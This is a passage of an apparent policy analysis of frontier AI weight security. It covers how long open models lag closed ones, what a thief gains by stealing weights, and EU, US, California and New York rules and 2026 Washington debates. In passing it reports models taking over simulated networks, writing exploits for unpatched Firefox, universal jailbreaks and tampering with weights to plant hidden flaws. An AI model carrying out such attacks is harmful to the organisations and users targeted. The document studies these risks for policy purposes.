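The published lags are for past models, however. A thief's advantage depends on how long open models will take to catch up with the stolen one, which nobody knows at the time of the theft. By Raschka's figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached its score 64 days before Moonshot published a model that matched it, Kimi K3.1 Pro. After a month of preparation, someone who stole Fable 5.1 at launch would have had about one month's advantage on that index, while someone who stole its predecessor, Fable 5, in June could have had almost four.

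#### Months in which a threshold falls

A three-month lead may be worth little if the newest models only do the same things slightly better, but it could be worth more if a dangerous ability appeared during those months. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave OpenAI's models a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

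AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as a thief would. But no human defenders were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the test doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-run company. Even so, Astra always succeeded at a task that Sol, one generation earlier, always failed, so on that task a thief with Astra would have an ability that a thief with Sol lacked entirely.

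Alexander doubts that catastrophic abilities will arrive so abruptly. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and that governments will clamp down after the first small attack. If he is right, attackers can do only limited harm in the months before the clampdown, and a short lead matters less. He admits that the strongest reply is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. A warning would also be less useful if the weights were stolen, because a government can't clamp down on a copy it doesn't know about.

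#### What defenders do with the time

A secret theft harms defenders most if they were relying on a head start. AISI calls the lag before everyone has similar abilities a "preparation time", when people with access to the best closed models can fix problems. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected defenders in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 brought comparable abilities to everyone. The paper's writers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits if its own caution looks wise.

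The outside evidence is mixed. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of a study of 13 large American companies with early access to Mythos. These companies disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than a comparison group of Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic had excluded. They disclosed only about 40 percent more than a group of 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may have been unusually good at finding flaws even without Mythos.

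Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until users install the repair. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the median time between writing a Firefox fix and releasing it was 19 days, while flaws in business software typically take many weeks or months to repair. Attackers can exploit flaws during that wait. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks against six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A four-month lead is thus ample for a browser but could be too short for a hospital's old software.

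Security also matters most at the start of a model's life. A thief who steals the model in its first week has it for almost the whole time that defenders are fixing flaws. By the fifth month, defenders will have fixed many of them, and a thief may be only weeks ahead of the public.

#### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert has argued that this overstates the danger. A few weeks before the end of October 2026, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level people feared in Mythos, yet there was little public sign of change more than a month after its release. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He expected that there would have been more incidents, but that existing trouble would have accelerated rather than a new kind of risk emerging.

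A surge of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for a change that will force the software industry into expensive, hard work, and he gives more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability. He still thinks a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker has to build a malicious website and get people to visit it.

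If Lambert's original view is right, M was small for Mythos, and preventing misuse could not have justified very costly security. But the release of GLM-5.3 is a poor guide to what a leak in April would have done, because defenders had already spent months using Mythos to find flaws by the time Z.ai published it. A thief in April would have had the same abilities before most of that work was done. The mild results Lambert observed may be partly due to this head start, which a leak would have destroyed. His evidence also covers only hacking, where defenders can use the same tools, and doesn't carry over to biological weapons.

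#### If the lag changes

A developer planning security that takes years to build has to guess how far open models will lag behind closed ones when it is finished. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch AI's figure for the lag in general capabilities rose from three months to four between its October 2025 and May 2026 studies. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed ones made in April 2026.

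More recent tests don't settle how much a thief would gain. Vals, an evaluation company, had models try to break into two simulated corporate systems. According to Mediafax, citing WIRED, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81 percent of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73 percent. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one organisation to reach another, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model, so an attacker might do better to run the weaker model many times than to steal the stronger one.

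Rivals can also shorten the lag without stealing any weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok at large scale. If that brings open models to within two months of the frontier, a thief who needs one month to prepare gets only one month's advantage. A developer that guards its weights but not its outputs may then be paying to protect a lead that rivals can reduce by training on those outputs.

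### When protection of an ageing model should lapse

As far as misuse is concerned, a developer can stop paying to protect a model once a thief could no longer get ahead of the public with it. If L is the lag, a the model's age and u the time a thief needs to prepare, all in months, the remaining advantage is

L − a − u,

or nothing if that is negative. With one month of preparation, protection loses its value after three months if the lag is four, and after six if the lag is seven.

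The developer can't safely set an end date for its weight security in advance, because L is known only when an open model catches up. It would be better to wait until a published model matches the guarded one on the dangerous ability itself, after both have been deliberately retrained to cause harm. The CyberGym and ExploitBench scores show how easily a developer that relies on one convenient test could end protection too early. A sound decision to end it would rarely need to be reversed, because nobody can withdraw the open model that justified it.

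A developer can also end a thief's advantage by publishing the model. Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 after about two months, so a thief who took it at launch and needed a month to prepare would have had at most a month to use it before it became public. The thief's gain in programming would probably have been smaller still, since Kimi K3 scored higher in Meta's own table. Publishing after two months affects a developer's case for security by shortening the thief's lead, but only if nobody else has caught up by then.

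Relaxing protection of old weights may save little, because a company presumably keeps them on many of the same systems as its new weights, which still need guarding. It might save more by dropping rules that slow its staff down, such as requiring two people to approve each use of an old model. It may also have reasons other than misuse to keep an old model closed, especially if customers still pay for it.

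### What a published model never replaces

Even a perfect open copy of last season's model leaves several things for a thief to take.

A thief could gain a model that the developer has not released at all. The lags above start from the day a closed model became available to the public, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer tests a model internally for two months before launch, a thief who takes it at the start of testing has a lead of 5 to 8 months instead of 3 to 6. For the first two months, even the developer's customers have nothing as good.

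A thief might also take a version that the developer gives only to trusted users, such as OpenAI's restricted models for security work, or one that has never had safety training. Publishing a weaker model gives away nothing comparable. But a model without safeguards is worth less to a thief if the safeguards in the public product work poorly. The testing group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals on almost any subject, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. Someone with a working jailbreak can misuse a closed model for the price of a subscription, so they have less to gain from stealing it. A stolen copy would still be useful after the developer fixed the jailbreak, though, because the developer can't change the copy.

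A thief also escapes the monitoring a developer can do when customers use a closed model. Copies of gpt-oss running outside OpenAI's control have never had such monitoring, but this doesn't reduce the value of monitoring what people do with Astra.

Revenue is easier to estimate. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at more than $65 billion. If a thief posted the best model of a company that size online and the company lost a tenth of its sales for six months, it would lose $3.25 billion, more than the $2.5 billion in losses that the hypothetical security budget has to prevent. The company would have good commercial reasons to pay for security even if nobody misused the weights. A tenth may be too high, since customers evidently still pay for the closed models even though, according to the same paper, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many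 of the jobs that produced this revenue. Some of these customers are buying reliability and support, which a thief can't copy. A spy agency that kept the weights to itself would cost the company much less.

A lead in automating AI research is the loss that published models reduce least, because a thief can use the stolen model to build a better one. Suppose the stolen model doubles the pace of research, which is one of Anthropic's thresholds for strong security. After six months, the thief will have done a year's worth of research, and will still be ahead when anyone can download an equally capable model.

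The thief would need enough computers to do this. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, although the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies a Chinese laboratory could run and how many experiments it could try, so its research might speed up by much less than a factor of two, but the theft could still save it months. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". By that estimate, a theft that saved a rival three months would remove a third to a half of the lead.

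## Rules that drop security duties for models weaker than a published one

Requiring a company to guard a model does little to prevent misuse if anyone can already download a better one. EU and US officials wrote this argument into their rules on weight security in 2025. The European rule is part of a voluntary code, while the American one was an export control that the government never enforced and moved to abolish in November 2026.

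Google and OpenAI reserve a similar right in their safety frameworks. An official exemption has wider effects, because one company's release can change what the rules require of all the others. Neither text was meant to let a developer stop guarding its strongest model just because a weaker one was public. The officials accepted the objection only for closed models weaker than the best open one.

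### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that could do harm on a very large scale. These duties start at about the scale of GPT-4, or 10<sup>25</sup> training operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the testing group Far.ai. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may prove compliance in other ways.

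In Commitment 6 of that chapter, signatories promise enough cybersecurity to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the promise covers a model's whole lifecycle and that the chapter also addresses insiders. The duty ends when the developer publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

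It makes sense to end the duty at publication, since nobody needs to steal weights they can download for free. Until then, the developer has to guard the weights, even if it has announced that it will release them. The duty also ends when the developer deletes the weights, but a company that stops selling a model and keeps a backup still has to protect the backup, at least until somebody publishes a better model.

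A signatory can claim the exemption for inferior models whether the better published model comes from the signatory itself, a competitor, or a company that never signed the Code. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta therefore has to satisfy the AI Act in some other way, but Google or OpenAI could still cite Meta's Muse Spark Open as a reason to stop guarding a weaker model under the Code.

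Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. It is unclear whether the Commission has used these powers over weight security, or how it would interpret the word "inferior".

### What counts as inferior

"Weaker" is hard to apply because a model can be better than another in one field and worse in the next. In a hypothetical case, a closed model scores 80 in biology and 60 in coding, while a published model scores 50 in biology and 95 in coding.

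| Possible meaning of "inferior" | Closed model | Published model | Is the closed model exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse on average | 70 | 72.5 | Yes |
| Worse in at least one field | 60 in coding | 95 in coding | Yes |
| Worse in every field | 80 in biology | 50 in biology | No |

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon would gain 30 points by stealing the closed model, so exempting it would defeat the purpose of the commitment. That counts against the first two meanings. But the third is so strict that it might exempt almost nothing, because developers test their models on dozens of tasks and even a mediocre model tends to beat the published one on at least one of them, perhaps Portuguese translation.

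The sensible course is to compare only the abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and to require the published model to be better at each of them. The exemption does not state this explicitly, nor does it specify whether to compare the models as released or after an attacker has retrained them.

This problem arises with real models. Muse Spark 1.2 did worse than the open Kimi K3 at programming but better at using tools, so if Meta had signed the Code, its lawyers could have argued either way about whether the company had to secure the model in September 2026.

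The phrase "at least one model" creates a smaller difficulty. Suppose one published model is better than the closed model at biology and another is better at hacking. A thief could download both, so for most purposes they would gain nothing by stealing the closed model. But because no single published model is better at everything, a strict reading would still require the developer to guard the closed one. This caution may be right for an attack that needs both skills in one system.

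The Code also eases duties under what the speaker in the Far.ai talk calls the "safer models" clause. He gives the hypothetical example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company shows that Opus, the strongest, is safe and gives the other two similar protections, it has little further work to do on them. This clause relies on the developer's own safety work on a stronger model, whereas under Commitment 6 a developer may rely on another developer's release, even if that developer did no safety work.

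### The American export rule

The American exemption came from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. The framework created a control numbered 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b using 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s. At about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, close to the chip's rated speed for ordinary training, that comes to at most 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about a thirteenth of the American threshold.

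A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, and BIS would by default refuse one for most countries. An exception let companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories store the weights in most of the world if they met certain security conditions. The rule set no requirements for guarding weights on servers in the United States, so it covered only part of what weight security is for.

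BIS's reasons for the control closely resemble the developers' reasons for expensive security. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might keep the model's abilities permanently, and after even one diversion it would be hard to prevent further copying. BIS nonetheless exempted published weights. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. For example, small firms had used them to build some of the best translation software, and independent researchers could study their safety.

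BIS then applied the same reasoning to weaker closed models. Once a strong model is public, it wrote, anyone seeking a model for hostile purposes "will have no incentive to divert the model weights of less powerful closed models". This is close to the argument that developers' open-weight releases undercut their case for costly weight security. BIS also wanted to spare closed-model developers unnecessary expense, and expected controls on models behind the frontier to fail because foreign companies would offer similar models.

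### Counting operations instead of comparing models

In its explanation, BIS described the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the legal text sets a threshold in training operations. The threshold is the number of operations someone would need to match the most advanced published model using the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations is exempt. A combination of widely used benchmarks determines which published model is the most advanced.

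Suppose a company publishes a model that it trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a rival has a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The lower figure does not by itself exempt the closed model, because the exemption depends on how many operations published methods would need, which may differ from the number the company actually used.

| How the company trained its published model | Operations needed with published methods | Closed model at 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
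|---|---|---|
| As efficiently as published methods allow | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Exempt |
| Wastefully | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Needs a licence |
| With better, secret methods | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Exempt |

Counting operations is practical because a developer knows roughly how many it will use before training starts, whereas test scores come later and people dispute them. BIS called the count a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures.

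But a closed model can be exempt under this test and still be stronger than the published one. BIS observed that secret improvements let closed developers get more ability out of the same computing power. If the rival's methods are twice as efficient as the published ones, its 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations are equivalent to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> with the published methods, which is more than the published model needed. A thief would then have good reason to steal the exempt model.

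This mismatch would have grown over time. To give companies certainty, BIS decided that the limit on operations should not fall as methods improve. Otherwise an unchanged model could be exempt one year and controlled the next. As a result, a limit based on the methods of 2025 would also have applied to a model trained in 2027 with much better ones.

The American text also settled the question that the EU text leaves open, but it used an average score to identify the best published model.

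#### Models built on other models

The American text also exempted models that a company had developed from a published one, unless the extra training was substantial. The limit was 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 percent of the number in the exemption for weaker models, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanation gives the first figure as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and law firms' summaries of the limits disagree, but the text of the control has 2.5.)

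If the threshold for weaker models was 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a company could train the best published model further with up to a quarter of that, 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, keep the result secret, and export the weights without a licence. The extra training could use more than six times the computing that went into gpt-oss-120b, so the result might easily be stronger than anything available to the public.

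Publishing a model could also reduce the number of training operations counted for a closed model trained on its outputs. Suppose a small closed model takes 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, more than a tenth of them on the outputs of a larger model that took 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the larger model was closed, BIS added its training operations to the small model's, for a total of at least 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which put the small model under control. If the company had published the larger model, BIS would have added only the operations used to generate the outputs, and the small model would probably have stayed below the threshold.

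### How the American rule ended

The rule had no effect in practice, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. A year later, a legal decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the rule was still in force on paper but that the department was acting as though it were already gone. The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether such an exemption changes what companies publish.

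The promised replacement took a long time. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reports that the department withdrew one draft, on chips, in March 2026. On 16 November BIS released a new rule that removes the 4E091 control, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule was to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the repeal largely confirms the existing situation.

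The new rule controls chips and rented computing power but has no equivalent control on weights. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips. A thief could run a copy of a model the size of Muse Spark on about a dozen H100s, so the rule would not stop someone from using stolen weights. It might slow a Chinese laboratory that wanted to run thousands of copies to speed up its research. The limit does not depend on which models have been published.

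The government can still restrict a particular closed model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with extra safeguards. Because the department never published its criteria, a company that receives such a letter has no stated exemption to cite, even if an open model is just as capable.

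### What one release does to other companies' duties

With the notation used earlier for a thief's gain, a developer has to guard a closed model at level s only while

s > max(d, r),

where d is its own best open model and r is the best from anyone else. For simplicity this treats ability as a single number and ignores ties. Suppose the best open model scores 58 and five companies have closed models at 60, 64, 66, 70 and 75. All five have a duty to guard their models. If a sixth company then publishes a model at 68, the duty disappears for the first three, who had no say in the decision.

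If the scores measure the dangerous ability correctly, those three companies are right to stop spending, at least where misuse is concerned, because the harm comes from the release itself. But the exemption gives companies just behind the frontier a financial reason to welcome strong open models, whatever they think of the risks.

A company can also shed some of its own security duties by publishing a model. If it has closed models scoring 66 and 75 and publishes one scoring 68, it no longer has to guard the weaker closed model but must still guard the stronger one. To drop the duty for its best model, it would have to publish that model or a better one, and for a leading company the savings on security would probably be trivial compared with the lost sales.

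The incentive is worse if "inferior" means worse on average. A developer could train an open model that is excellent at coding and knows almost nothing about biology. Releasing it might be responsible in itself, but its high average could exempt the developer from securing a closed model that is weaker at coding and dangerous in biology. This exemption makes less sense the more dangerous knowledge the developer has kept out of the open model.

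Under the American rule, a developer could have gained more by publishing its weights. To send closed weights to an Indian company, it would have needed a licence and could expect a refusal. It could have posted the same weights online without a licence, making them available to the Indian company and everyone else, including the Chinese military. BIS's reasons for generally permitting publication were based on the open models of early 2025. It promised to watch for new risks, and it would have had to judge whether publishing a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations created one.

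An exemption could avoid most of these problems if a regulator had to confirm, before the developer relaxed its security, that published models match the developer's model on each dangerous ability after retraining. The American rule came closer to this than the European one in at least one respect, because a company could ask BIS to classify its model or rely on official technical opinions.

### California and New York

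California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, makes no comparison with published models. It requires these companies to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) uses the same wording and adds that companies must update the framework at least once a year. The law sets no required level of security, so a developer could comply by honestly describing modest protections.

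"Unreleased" most naturally describes the weights, not the product. On that reading, the law covers a model that millions of people use through an app, as long as its weights stay secret. If the developer publishes the weights, they drop out of this part of the framework, much as they do in Europe. A rival's release doesn't change the developer's duties, so the developer has no incentive under this rule to welcome one. But the developer must keep describing protections for an old model that is no longer worth stealing.

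The European exemption overlooks the risk of "modification". An intruder might alter a model's weights instead of copying them, for example to make the model insert hidden flaws into the software it writes. This would harm customers who rely on that model even if a much better one was free to download. A company may therefore have good reason to protect a weaker closed model's weights from tampering even long after it stops worrying about theft. Publishing the weights helps, because anyone can then check a suspicious copy against the original.

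The California Legislature was also more cautious than BIS about weaker models. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), it warned that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may require further legislation. A closed model can be dangerous even if it is weaker than the best open model. The warning is still compatible with the European exemption, because such a model may add nothing to the risk from a more dangerous one that is already public.

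New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets security duties without comparing a model to open ones, at least as its supporters have described it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that prefers the act to California's law, says the act requires cybersecurity protections and tells companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. A law with both requirements would make it harder for a company to escape the duty to guard a dangerous model by publishing it. The paper describes the bill as legislators passed it in 2025, and they have since amended it.

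## How Washington has read the two policies

Senators first took notice when a limited release leaked. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have expected the leak, given how little it had done to control the release, and asked how it had assessed the risks. Six weeks later Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download. Its weights couldn't leak because they were already public, but the senators' worry about misuse applied to it at least as much.

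In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict them yet, because the evidence did not justify restrictions. It also wanted officials to be ready to act if the risks grew.

### Two passages in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration went further a year later and promoted open models. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) argued that start-ups can use such models without depending on one supplier, and that many businesses and governments have data too sensitive to send to a closed-model company. It stated: "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values." According to FedScoop (2025), officials also saw "geostrategic" value in open models, which could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

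The law firm Steptoe quotes another passage, in which the same officials said they wanted to help companies "actively protect AI innovations from security risks, including malicious cyber actors, insider threats". Steptoe reads this as a response to trade secret theft.

The two passages are compatible if one covers the models a company gives away and the other covers the models it keeps. The plan leaves that choice to the developer, but officials set no level of danger above which a company should keep a model.

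The two goals are also in some tension. *Leading* open models have to be close to the frontier, so achieving the first goal well enough would weaken the misuse argument for the second.

### The June order and Kimi K3

The next big step was the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. According to Mayer Brown (2026), its aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries and creating a voluntary framework for deploying frontier models securely.

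Under the order, developers can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, who get early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

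This arrangement depends on weight security, although nobody presented it that way. If someone steals the weights in the first week, attackers get the model before the companies that run power grids or hospitals, which were supposed to have a head start.

In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price and shook investors' confidence in the American lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and improperly training on the outputs of American models. Axios reported that the administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of such training, known as distillation.

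OpenAI's closed models carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face, yet Shivam writes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that American officials took up the incident in a debate about restricting open models. The incident is weak evidence for such restrictions, because closed weights did not prevent the attack and an open model helped Hugging Face investigate it.

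### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July, with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as its most visible supporter. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted 25 companies and groups at the launch. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft listed more than 270 signatories.

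On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by Dario Amodei. He and the signatories agreed on more than the coverage suggested.

| Question | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government ban open models? | No, and it should avoid premature restrictions | No, because a ban on businesses would not stop hostile states or criminals |
| Do open models help users? | Yes, through wider access, more competition and greater control | Yes, though they increase competition "at least for some use cases" |
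| Do they make AI safer? | They may be one of the most important ways to do so | The opposite seems at least as likely |
| What should decide the safeguards? | Real and demonstrated harms | Mandatory tests before release, for all sufficiently capable models |
| What about distillation? | It is usually legitimate, and targeted rules should deal with unlawful extraction | Targeted rules, including a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |

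They disagreed mainly about whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models. The signatories reasoned from cybersecurity, where attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need something comparable. Amodei reasoned from biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case, and he gave the American vaccine programme of 2020 as an example. Both could be right about their own field. If so, a developer might safely publish a model that is good at hacking but should withhold one that is good at biology. Neither a ban on open models nor a general welcome for them would allow for that difference.

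They also disagreed about timing. If regulators wait for "demonstrated" harm in the world, they will act after people have downloaded the weights. But the signatories mentioned evaluation and adversarial testing, so they may have meant harm demonstrated in a laboratory. If so, the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether tests should be compulsory.

The letter's signatories wanted companies to use a mixture of models, "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and running cheaper ones for everything else. Google and OpenAI could sign that without contradicting their own business, since it describes their product ranges. The letter didn't require signatories to publish a frontier model, and it didn't limit what they could spend on guarding one.

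Signing the letter required OpenAI to be careful about distillation, because the letter defends the practice and OpenAI has complained elsewhere about rivals who train on its outputs. The letter allows for both positions by separating ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction, but it doesn't say where one becomes the other. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) called the defence of distillation the only surprising part of the letter.

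On 27 July Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, IBM, SpaceX and more than 30 other companies, to develop and share open security tools. Google and OpenAI did not join, and neither did Anthropic. Shivam infers that opposing restrictions is a broad and easy commitment, while contributing code, models and research is narrower and more demanding. That seems right, but it is little evidence of how well Google and OpenAI guard their own weights. The alliance's first contributions include a safer format for storing models, tools for finding bugs and a way to check that nobody has tampered with software updates. A company could contribute or withhold such tools whether its own weight security is poor or excellent.

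### Who stood to gain

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and open models create demand for them among thousands of companies that run their own AI, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune on the day of the letter. DoorDash, which also signed, later told congressional investigators that it used Chinese open models. Restrictions would raise costs for a company like that.

Anthropic's interest is just as plain, because it sells access to closed models that compete with cheaper ones customers can download. Amodei conceded that banning Chinese models from American businesses "would protect US AI companies from competition", but wrote that this had never been his goal. The measures he does support, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, would also help Anthropic by slowing the Chinese companies that undercut its prices. This interest gives officials a reason to check his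 claims independently, though it doesn't make them false.

Google and OpenAI had interests on both sides. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* observed that their signatures left Anthropic alone in defending a business model all three companies depend on. But Google would also lose something from a ban, even if it earned more from its closed models than its open ones. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, responded to the letter by pointing to more than 300 million downloads of its open Gemma models.

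Amodei's testing proposal is some evidence against the simplest version of the charge that Anthropic uses safety to protect its business. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would favour expensive duties for everyone. Amodei welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, and he didn't ask the government to require costly weight security of anyone. This evidence is imperfect because his proposal would cover capable open models, which are the ones that threaten Anthropic's sales.

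### The August exemption

On 4 August, White House officials met the leading AI companies to discuss the testing framework Trump had ordered in June. The White House had not published the framework, so what is known about it comes from unnamed people, whose accounts differ.

Bloomberg reported that officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open models would not face government testing (*China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, The Straits Times). Ramkumar (2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Wall Street Journal) and Hess (2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, DigiTimes) reported that open models made by American companies were exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*) reported that the policy would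 not apply to any open models.

These accounts may all be accurate. Ramkumar's sources said that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would have to submit them, under a voluntary programme. A framework limited to those models would leave out every open model, American or Chinese. Each newspaper may have reported the part that most interested its sources. This is the most likely explanation, but it can't be confirmed without the framework's text.

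The exemption is hard to defend as a safety measure. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet have the advanced abilities of the best American ones. If that was the reason for the exemption, it was unnecessary, because a model without state-of-the-art hacking ability would not be tested anyway. The exemption makes a difference only when an open model reaches that level, and testing then matters more for it than for a closed model because its release is permanent.

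A practical reason is easier to see. American officials can't expect a Chinese company to volunteer its model for their inspection. If they tested American open models but not Chinese ones, they would delay the products they wanted to promote without delaying the Chinese competition. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and warned that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours.

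For a developer that releases both closed and open-weight models, the framework as reported is stricter on the closed ones. If OpenAI builds a closed model with the best hacking ability available, the government wants to see it before release. If OpenAI published the weights of the same model, the government would ask for nothing. OpenAI is very unlikely to do this, because it would lose the sales, but the government's programme would not prevent it. The decision would depend entirely on the company's own safety framework.

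### Congress takes up open models

Legislators have mostly worried about American companies' dependence on Chinese models. In April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security announced a joint inquiry with the House's China committee into the growing use of those models, including open-weight ones (*Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). The chairmen were also concerned that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract abilities from American models.

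On 1 September a House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to support American open models and remove barriers to their use, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The department would also have to assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including censorship, weak protection of Americans' data, and help with biological or nuclear weapons. No full committee vote had been reported by early December.

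A model counts as American under the bill if Americans developed it and made it available, so gpt-oss, Gemma and Muse Spark Open would presumably all qualify. Evans' office describes the risk assessment as applying only to foreign models. That limit makes sense for censorship and for data that might reach Beijing, but much less for biological weapons, because a terrorist can get the same help from an American model as from an equally capable Chinese one. Amodei had written in July that the risk of misuse does not depend on where an open model comes from.

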